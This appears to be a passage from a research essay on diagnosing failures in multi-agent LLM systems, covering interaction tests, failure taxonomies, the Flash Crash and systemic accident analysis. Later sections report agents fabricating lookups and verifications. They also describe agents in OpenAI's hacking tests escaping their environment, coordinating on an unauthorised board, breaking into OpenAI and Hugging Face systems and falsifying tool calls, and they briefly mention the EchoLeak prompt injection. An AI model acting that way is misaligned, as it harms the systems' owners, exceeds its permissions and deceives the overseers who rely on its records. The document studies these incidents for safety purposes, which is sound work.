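To test the date failure, the developer builds a second version of each agent. The new planner writes the month first, and the new executor reads the day first. The developer then runs all four combinations many times and records the success rate of each.

| | Executor reads month first (as built) | Executor reads day first |
|---|---|---|
| Planner writes day first (as built) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
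| Planner writes month first | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Let $f_{pe}$ be the success rate, where $p$ is 1 if the developer has changed the planner and $e$ is 1 if the developer has changed the executor. The average effect of changing the planner is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(f_{10}-f_{00})+(f_{11}-f_{01})\big]=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.9-0.1)+(0.1-0.9)\big]=0,$$

and the average effect of changing the executor is also zero. Neither version of either agent is better than the other. Only the match between them matters, and the interaction contrast measures this:

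$$I=f_{11}-f_{10}-f_{01}+f_{00}=0.1-0.9-0.9+0.1=-1.6.$$

If the effects of the two changes simply added up, $I$ would be zero.

A developer who tests a repair to the planner alone sees the success rate rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and has good reason to think the planner caused the failure. A colleague who tests a repair to the executor alone finds equally good evidence that the executor caused it. If they release both repairs, the success rate falls back to 0.1.

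The averages are exactly zero only because of the versions the developer chose. If the new planner spelled out the month ("3 April"), either executor would read it correctly and the averages would be 0.4. The developer should therefore look at all four success rates, as in this comparison of typical patterns.

| Failure | Neither changed | First changed | Second changed | Both changed | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
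| Mismatched dates | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1.6 |
| Mismatched dates, new planner spells out the month | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Two separate mistakes, each enough to ruin the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 |
| One mistake by the first agent, which the second passes on | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Two separate mistakes also produce a contrast far from zero, so the contrast alone does not establish an interaction failure. The pattern in the second row is also ambiguous, because a single mistake by the first agent would produce it if the developer's change to the second agent added a check that catches the mistake. In both cases, the developer has to compare each agent with its specification to tell which kind of failure occurred.

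With 20 runs of each combination, the contrast of −1.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.26. Detecting small interactions takes far more runs. Measuring a contrast as precisely as the effect of one change requires about four times as many runs in total.

### What the earliest-error rule would report

Zhang and colleagues require a decisive error to be a mistake. If following a specification is never a mistake, no step qualifies as a decisive error, but a benchmark with one label per failure still needs a label. An annotator who knows the right date might reason that writing "04/03" at step 1 would have prevented the failure, as would reading the date correctly at step 2. The rule selects the earlier step, so the annotator would label the planner.

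The planner gets the label because it acted first. If the executor had proposed a date for the planner to read, the executor would have gotten the label for the same mismatch. The other definitions do no better. Choosing the step that made failure inevitable selects the executor's, because the date could still have come out right until the executor acted. Looking for the largest drop in prefix value reveals almost nothing, because the system as built starts with only a 10% chance of success. Dividing credit between the two changes, as Causal Agent Replay does between steps, gives each change zero credit.

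### A procedure for larger systems

1. Check each component alone. Give it the inputs it received in the failed run and compare its output with its own specification. If it breaks the specification, correct that mistake first and rerun the system.
2. Swap components one at a time for others built to the same specification, such as the same role with a different model. If the failure survives every swap, the specifications or the connections are more likely to be at fault than any one model.
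3. Change the specifications, first singly and then in pairs, and measure success as in the two-by-two test.
4. Find the smallest set of changes that restores success. If changes to different components work equally well, and all components passed the first check, the fault lies in how they fit together. The developer can then choose the cheapest repair.

The first step is often the hardest, because many agents have only a prompt such as "book the delivery", which sets no date format. The developer then has to write the missing specification, and may notice the mismatch while doing so. Swaps can also mislead, because the failure may disappear for an unrelated reason. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that a new model version can fundamentally change how the whole system behaves.

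Starting with single changes and working upwards is safer than starting with a large set and shrinking it, as delta debugging does. In the date example, changing both agents brings the failure back, so anyone who started with both changes would conclude that they were useless.

The number of combinations grows quickly. With two versions of each of $n$ components there are $2^n$ combinations, or 1,024 for ten components. The system as built, every single change and every pair of changes come to

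$$1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

combinations, or 56 for ten components. At 20 runs each, and at Magentic-One's speed in the FAMAS experiments, those 56 would take about 127 hours.

A dependency graph can shorten the list to pairs of agents that exchange information. Ten agents in a chain have nine such pairs, which leaves 20 combinations and about 45 hours of runs. The shorter list misses pairs that interact through something the graph leaves out, such as a shared file.

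The developer can screen the system with only six combinations, the system as built and five others. The developer changes each component in a different set of three of the five. There are ten such sets, one for each component. If a single component is at fault, the three combinations that change it succeed. If one pair is mismatched like the dates, the two or four combinations that change exactly one component of the pair succeed. That pattern narrows the 45 possible pairs to three, which the developer can test separately. The screening takes about 14 hours, but it works only if the system has one such fault and the other changes are harmless. It will not reliably find a failure that needs three particular components.

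### MAST and the limits of labels

Researchers rarely run such tests on real failures. They more often classify failures by reading logs. The best-known scheme for this is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) introduced it, based on 150 runs analysed closely with expert annotators. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was 0.88. The full dataset contains more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven frameworks.

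MAST's 14 types of failure, which Kong and colleagues used for Aegis, fall into three categories: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) links these to three places where someone could check the work: each agent's specifications, the handovers between agents and the criteria for deciding whether the task is complete.

The labels help describe what went wrong, but they do not identify a cause. The date failure fits all three categories, since nobody specified a common format, the agents read the same text differently and nobody checked the booking. The share of failures labelled as misalignment is therefore not the share of interaction failures, because it can include agents that violated their instructions by ignoring another agent's message and leave out mismatches that an annotator filed under system design. High agreement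 shows that annotators apply the categories consistently, but they could still be wrong about what would have prevented the failure.

Some failures also fit no category well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three cases in which agents estimated probabilities together. In one, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, which counts as a communication failure. In another, later agents accepted weak evidence without checking it. In the third, the agents moved towards a midpoint because they sought consensus, and no single MAST type clearly matched.

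### Failures in communication between agents

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Language models labelled 3,211 failed debates, and their labels agreed well with human annotations on a sample. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates and had problems reaching a consensus in 83.4%. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because almost any debate that ends in a wrong answer can count as a failure to recover.

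Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of the successes, so finding an error in a failed run is weak evidence that the error affected the outcome. The table shows how common several problems were in each group.

| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
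| Failure to recover | 37% | 94% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Wrong framing that persists | 8% | 60% |

Individual errors were equally common in successes and failures, but problems in how the group handled those errors were far more common in failures. Some of that difference may come from the labelling. The model that annotated the successes did not know the outcome, whereas the labels for the failures seem to come from summaries written to explain a failure.

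Pitre and colleagues also tested systems that differed in only one respect on the same questions, which comes closer to showing what causes failures. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Reasoning errors became rarer, but groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer, as one would expect if the weak point is how the agents combine their answers. However, letting agents search for evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, a larger effect than any change to the team's structure. Many of these failures may therefore have happened simply because the agents lacked the facts.

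In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 executions. Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing. A verifier may accept such a message because it is still well formed, just as the analyst would accept "40 million, 55 million" without the currencies.

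Under these faults, agents connected in a flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for a sequence and 3.2% for a hierarchy. Nearly all of the advantage came from faults in the last handover, where evidence goes to a verifier or decision agent. The flat arrangement often gave that agent another route to the same evidence. For faults at the two earlier points, the arrangements differed by less than one percentage point, so the overall gap depends on how many faults the experiment placed in that last handover.

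Zhou and colleagues also ran a test similar to the swapping step above. On matched cases, switching to the flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failures, while switching the language model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%. A developer who kept replacing models would have missed the more effective repair. However, each failure began with a fault planted in one message, and the arrangement determined whether the system could succeed despite the fault, so these are not pure interaction failures.

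### Coherent components with an incoherent total

Logic alone can sometimes expose an interaction failure. Suppose one agent puts the probability that a company will meet its revenue target at 0.84, and another puts the probability that it will miss at 0.89. Each number is a valid probability, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and these add up to 1.73. If the system bought a bet at each of these prices, each paying 1 if it won, it would pay 1.73 and get back 1.

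Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, measures the problem as the distance from the system's answers to the nearest consistent ones. For $m$ outcomes of which exactly one must occur, with probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_m$, this distance is usually

$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{\left|\sum_i p_i-1\right|}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

In the example, the nearest consistent probabilities are 0.475 and 0.525, at a distance of $0.73/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.52$. In one of Kotawala's cases, four specialists each estimated the probability that the largest American AI IPO of 2026 would come from their sector. No specialist knew that the four sectors covered every possibility, and their probabilities added up to 2.50.

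Kotawala proves that when each component answers its own share of the questions, checking the components separately guarantees consistent answers only if no constraint links the questions of different components. If one does, some answers pass every separate check but still conflict. Among 1,876 groups of linked questions put to four language models, between 33% and 94% of the combined answers were inconsistent, depending on the type of link. Calculating the nearest consistent answers solved the problem, but giving the models search results, telling them how the outcomes were divided or having another model combine the answers did not.

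This measure needs no annotator or replay, but someone has to list the constraints first. It also does not identify which agent was misled, and a consistent answer of 0.475 may be far from the truth. Two agents with different evidence can contradict each other even if both are well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often they are right. But if the specification required each agent to consult all the evidence, one of them may have failed to do so. Whether a failure counts as a component's mistake or as an interaction therefore depends partly on how much the specifications require.

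### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Programs in financial markets affected one another long before language models did. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Investigators have attributed the crash to different causes.

In September 2010 the staffs of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. According to the edited summary of the report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the market was already under strain when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was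 set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon resold them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices began to recover soon after, though the fund's program kept selling for several minutes.

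A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically to protect the firms from extreme prices. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses left some shares with almost no buyers or sellers. Many trades took place at a penny or less, or at prices as high as $100,000.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, so their programs would have passed a check against their usual behaviour. But according to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), the same research concluded that, although these traders did not trigger the crash, their response to the selling made prices more volatile.

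The CFTC (2015) charged a single London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with spoofing, or placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. It alleged that his program had put almost $200 million of downward pressure on E-Mini prices for over two hours, and that this contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. The CFTC (2016) announced that he had pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a proposed civil settlement, he also admitted manipulating the market on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

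Aldrich and colleagues examined the day's trading at the millisecond level and concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. Like the regulators in 2010, they attributed the crash to market conditions combined with a large sale carried out in a disruptive way.

Menkveld and Yueshen propose another mechanism in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Traders normally keep prices aligned across markets by buying in one and selling in another, but the two researchers found signs that this activity broke down before the crash. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the fund sold most of its contracts after the breakdown and lost an estimated $99 million to $230 million by doing so, which would make it a victim.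 Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive", and Yueshen says the true cause remains unknown.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Sarao's orders could have contributed to a fragile market without being enough to cause the crash, and the fund could have both worsened the fall and suffered from it. Separating the contributions would require rerunning the afternoon without the fund's sale, without the spoofing, and without either, which is impossible. The closest comparison is the same fund's earlier sale of as many contracts, which lasted more than five hours and used methods that took price and time into account. The sale on 6 May lasted 20 minutes, but the market was also under unusual strain, so the comparison does not isolate the program's effect.

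The crash is a less clear example than the mismatched dates of a failure that no single component caused, because spoofing was illegal and a selling program that ignores prices is arguably defective. It still shows why a failure can be repaired before people agree on its cause. In 2010 the regulators introduced a five-minute pause in trading for any covered share whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Such a pause can slow a chain reaction no matter which trader started it.

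### Is it simply a design error?

One can reply that an interaction failure does have a single cause: whoever connected the components failed to define the interface properly. This is true of the date failure, which one line requiring both agents to use the form "2026-04-03" would have prevented. A developer can confirm this by adding the line and rerunning the system. Fixing the interface is also better than changing the planner, because its day-first dates may suit other agents that read its messages.

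Even if we accept the reply, the failure still cannot be attributed to a step, because the designer made the decision before step 1. A method that must choose an agent and a step from the trajectory will be wrong whichever it chooses. A benchmark would have to allow "the interface between planner and executor" as an answer. Why nobody compared the two specifications is a separate question about the organisation that built the system.

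The reply is weaker when nobody designed the interface. The fund, the trading firms and the exchange each built their own part of the market. Regulators could have set more rules, but to predict this loop they would have needed to know how the firms' programs would respond to one another. Agents from separate companies may soon interact in much the same way.

Blaming the design can also explain too much, because after any failure someone can name a rule that would have prevented it. If the analyst adds wrongly, for example, they can say the designer should have required a second calculation. A useful limit is to call something a design error only if a careful designer could have found it beforehand with the information available. The date mismatch clearly qualifies, since anyone who read the two specifications side by side would have seen it. The flotation question also qualifies if whoever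 divided it knew that only one sector could win. When a group of agents settles too early on a wrong answer, the designer could have found the problem only by running the agents together, not by comparing their specifications.

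## Investigating the whole system instead of one root cause

Comparing combinations of components, as in the test for interaction failures, reveals faults only in the parts that a developer thinks to change. The developer is unlikely to think of an alarm that an engineer switched off last year, or of a manager's decision to let a run continue. Researchers who study accidents in industry, aviation and medicine have argued for decades that investigators should examine such decisions too, and that looking for a single root cause makes them stop too early.

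### Objections to a single root cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are almost inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are tightly coupled, meaning that each process triggers the next too quickly for anyone to step in. In such systems, several faults that would be trivial alone can add up to a disaster. A group of agents that passes results on automatically is tightly coupled, and having a person read each handover loosens the coupling. Perrow's argument casts doubt on the value of finding the decisive error, because correcting it may prevent only that particular combination of faults.

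In *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), the physician Richard Cook argued that large systems always contain faults and keep working because people and safeguards compensate for them. He concluded that an accident needs several faults at once, so calling one of them the root cause is a mistake. He also warned that hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Annotators and judges face this problem whenever they read a log knowing that the run failed. Cook's claim that accidents need several faults fits a hospital better than a small group of agents with no safeguards, where one wrong figure can make the run fail.

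Nancy Leveson, an engineer, objects to treating an accident as a chain of events. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she points out that investigators choose where the chain begins, often at an event they already know how to explain. In her model, safety is a problem of control. An accident happens when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep its parts from doing harm together, even if every part works as specified. An agent system's trajectory is also a chain of events. It begins when the user sets the task, so a method that must choose a step from it cannot identify a cause that came earlier.

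In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. They concluded that each manual rests on assumptions about how accidents happen, that the causes investigators find reflect those assumptions, and that organisations then fix the causes found. The whole-log prompt of Zhang and colleagues is an extreme case because it requires the judge to always name an agent.

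*The Problem with Root Cause Analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) reviews how well root cause analysis has worked in hospitals, which borrowed the method from industry. It objects to the name because it suggests that there is one cause to find. It also criticises weak remedies, such as reminding staff to take care. Adding "check your work" to an agent's prompt is a similar remedy. Another of the paper's criticisms is that each incident is studied separately. Automated attribution has an advantage here, because a developer can easily compare hundreds of failed runs.

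### A payment sent twice

Leveson's method for investigating accidents is called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). A hypothetical failure shows how it works. A company uses four agents to pay its suppliers. At step 13, agent 3 orders a payment of €8,000, but the bank's interface does not respond in time. At step 14, agent 3 orders the payment again, and both orders go through.

An annotator would probably label agent 3 and step 14, because the company would have lost nothing without the second order. A CAST investigation has five parts.

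1. The investigators define the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints. The loss is €8,000. The hazard is that the system sends money the company does not owe. One constraint is that the system must not order a second payment for an invoice until it has established what happened to the first.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information comes back. Agent 3 controls payments through the bank's interface. Engineers control agent 3 through its instructions and watch it through alarms. The finance manager approves payments above €10,000 and can suspend the agents.
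3. They examine each controller in turn, asking what it did, what information it lacked and why its decision made sense at the time.
4. They look for problems that affect several controllers, such as poor communication or gradual changes. Here the agents could at first only read account balances. When the company later allowed them to make payments, nobody reviewed the old rules.
5. They recommend changes and decide who will check that the changes work.

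The third part might produce this table.

| Controller | Decision | Missing feedback | Why it made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | Ordered the payment again | Whether the first order had gone through | Its instructions said to retry after any timeout |
| Engineer who wrote the instructions | Applied the retry rule to every tool | News that agent 3 could now make payments | Reading a balance twice does no harm |
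| Engineer on duty | Switched off the alarm for duplicate payments | How many real duplicates it had caught | It gave 40 false alarms a week |
| Finance manager | Looked at neither payment | Any list of payments below €10,000 | The limit had worked well with human clerks |

Saying that an action "made sense" to an agent means only that the agent's instructions and inputs made the action likely. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* similarly uses its category of cognitive errors to describe observable behaviour, without assuming human-like thought.

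The label "agent 3, step 14" is correct but incomplete. A developer with only this label would probably tell agent 3 to check the first payment before repeating it, but the interface gives the agent no way to check. The CAST analysis suggests that the interface should report the status of each order and reject a second order for the same invoice. Rejecting the second order would also prevent a double payment if a different agent submitted the invoice twice. The company could also improve the alarm and review an agent's instructions whenever the agent gets a new tool.

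Ordinary software makes retries safe by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a language model writes its request anew each time, so a key derived from the wording may not match. The company should therefore base the rejection rule's key on the invoice number.

CAST does not establish which of these changes would have been enough. The company could test them by replaying the run in a copy of its payment system with one change at a time.

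### Incident analysis for AI agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, adapts methods from safety research to AI. It draws partly on an aviation scheme that sorts causes into four levels: the organisation, supervision, the conditions in which people worked, and their unsafe acts. The paper's own framework has three categories that also form a chain, in which system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors. These errors are failures to observe, understand, decide or act.

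In the payment example, agent 3 treated a missing answer as a failed payment, which is an error of understanding. The interface that reported no status is a contextual factor, and the retry rule in the agent's instructions is a system factor. The finance manager's limit and the disabled alarm don't clearly fit any of these three categories, although the aviation scheme has levels for them. The framework therefore explains the agent's behaviour better than the company's.

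The most practical part of Ezell and colleagues' work is matching possible causes with the evidence needed to check them. They recommend that incident reports give exact model versions, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs. Developers would keep complete logs for investigators, along with a record of changes to the model's training and to the software around it. The record of changes can matter more than any trajectory. For example, after an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI wrote that the problem might have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

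Ezell and colleagues applied the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. Using public information, they could suggest factors in all three categories, but they could not determine whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised this and followed them anyway. The repair could depend on which of these happened.

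Official reporting schemes are even less settled about causes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Under the European Commission's template, reporters first describe what went wrong and the likely cause, then give root causes in the final report. Under the OECD's framework, they record whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether several systems interacted. How a report should record each system's contribution is still an open question.

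Many schemes also leave out near misses, which other high-risk industries collect systematically. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has occurred. If the bank had happened to reject the second payment, the company would have had the same faulty instructions and disabled alarm, but no loss. Investigators also cannot rely on alarms alone to find near misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

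### Where 95 failures began

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, a fresh instance of Claude, Anthropic's language model, read the run in full and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, any evidence against it, any response, and the controls that could have caught it.

The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. Of the faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information and 26% were fabrications, such as an agent reporting a lookup it never performed. In the Who&When runs, the fault was at the labelled decisive step in 40 cases, before it in 37 and after it in 11. When the fault came earlier, the plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent acted on it at the labelled step.

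In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 others, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully corrected the error. Typically, the system made a new plan based on the same false belief.

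These numbers make agents look worse at recovery than they are, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent noticed an error and corrected it, the run would often succeed and so be left out of the study. The numbers therefore describe only failed runs, not how often agents overlook evidence in general.

The table shows the controls that would have reached the most failures. A run can count towards several of them.

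| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs in which it was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 |
| A task description and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% | 17 |
| A rule for stopping when progress stalls | 40% | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 |

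Restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the system would have repeated it after being restored. These are all judgments from reading the logs. Wang and colleagues did not test any of the controls or check whether human annotators would agree with Claude.

Only 34 of the 95 runs contained a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure. Cook claims that accidents need several faults, but he would also count a check that failed to stop the first fault. By that standard, many of the other runs had a second fault too, because evidence went unused.

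Without relying on Claude's judgment, a plain text search of all 184 runs in Who&When showed that the model provider's content filter ended 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs by blocking a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the software around the agents then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the benchmark labels a different agent, not the orchestrator, as responsible for the failure. An earlier mistake may also have mattered, but correcting it would have saved the run only if the agents had then finished before the filter stopped them or avoided triggering it. This affects every accuracy score on the benchmark's Magentic-One runs, because a method can be marked correct for blaming the web-browsing agent when the filter ended the run.

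Nobody supervised the agents in these runs, so no fault in the study began with a human decision. Investigators have much more to examine when an incident happens inside a company.

### What the Hugging Face investigation established

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when the agents escaped their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI investigated, and so did three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them took part in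 the attack.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the researchers used around 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, to identify the agent that set up the board on 8 July and another that gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, while others refused. The main motive in the reasoning of those that joined was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

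If the agent that set up the board had done nothing, another would probably have set one up, although nobody has tested this. Other agents had created a similar board in May, and some used additional channels in July. The agent that set up the board is the obvious candidate for a single label, but its action alone probably made little difference, like one vote in Chockler and Halpern's 11–0 election.

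The combined records also explain behaviour that makes little sense in a single transcript. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. A judge that read only one such agent's log might call this a mistake, but the messages show that other agents had recruited these agents to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues matched messages with the agents that wrote and read them, and found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that originated with the same coordinator.

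These records covered only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers had to reconstruct when each one happened. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had falsified. The researchers found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out subtler falsifications. Methods that look for the faulty step normally assume that the recorded actions are the ones that took place.

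The outside investigation's scope left OpenAI's controls largely unexamined. OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, six about the models, their instructions and their behaviour, and one about the test. They excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. As Lundberg and colleagues would predict, the researchers learned most about what they had agreed to look for. Evidence about the controls comes mainly from OpenAI.

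In its technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier warnings.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board in June |
| 27 June | After an alarm, responders traced unusual activity to the hacking tests and the message board | On-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop |
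| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service | Staff took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | – | The tests resumed |

The agents found a new way to communicate on 8 July, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this history as a failure to act on several warnings. An investigator using CAST would look at the missing feedback. The responders in June knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or what the agents' communication meant. The investigator would then ask why letting the tests continue had seemed reasonable in June. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the practices behind its response.

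OpenAI also describes causes that predate the tests. While it was training one of the models involved, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common, and the training rewarded them. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 test tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Programs that monitor models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring.

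A single agent and step number could not represent all this. OpenAI's remedies also operate at several levels. They include more isolated test environments, training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and clearer rules about who can halt a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

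### What can be fixed today

Engineers can reply that a local cause is quicker to fix. They can change a prompt or block a faulty tool the same day, whereas changing how a company trains models or escalates warnings may take months. They can also test a claim about one step by replaying the run. They can't test a list of twelve contributing factors this way, and the list doesn't show them where to start.

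The reply is convincing for the many failures that do little harm and have an obvious repair, but the Hugging Face incident shows its limits. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI's staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, but two days later the agents were communicating by another route. The repairs were necessary, but they did not address the impossible tasks or the lack of monitoring. A local repair is a poor reason to end an investigation if the system can easily cause the same harm in another way.

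Systemic analysis, however, is too slow and expensive to do for every failed run in a benchmark. The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing on their seven questions. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation that also traced the behaviour to its origins in training could take weeks or months.

Automation makes an investigation less work but introduces errors. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on this model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents built on similar models can share the same weaknesses,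 and this applies to an investigating agent too.

The results also depend on the investigator. In the payment example, one team might stop at the finance manager's limit, while another might examine the budget that left the engineers too busy to repair the alarm. There is no reference label to check their answers against. CAST is also open to the objection that Lundberg and colleagues raise against older methods. Investigators who look for missing controls will find some after any accident, and hindsight will make them seem important.

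None of the work on AI agents described here tests whether systemic analysis prevents more failures than correcting a labelled step. Such a test would be easier to run on agents than on aircraft, because agents can fail hundreds of times without harming anyone. A company could randomly assign its recurring failures to two teams, one that corrects the labelled step and one that uses CAST. It could then count how often each kind of failure returns, how many new failures the repairs cause and how many hours each team spends.
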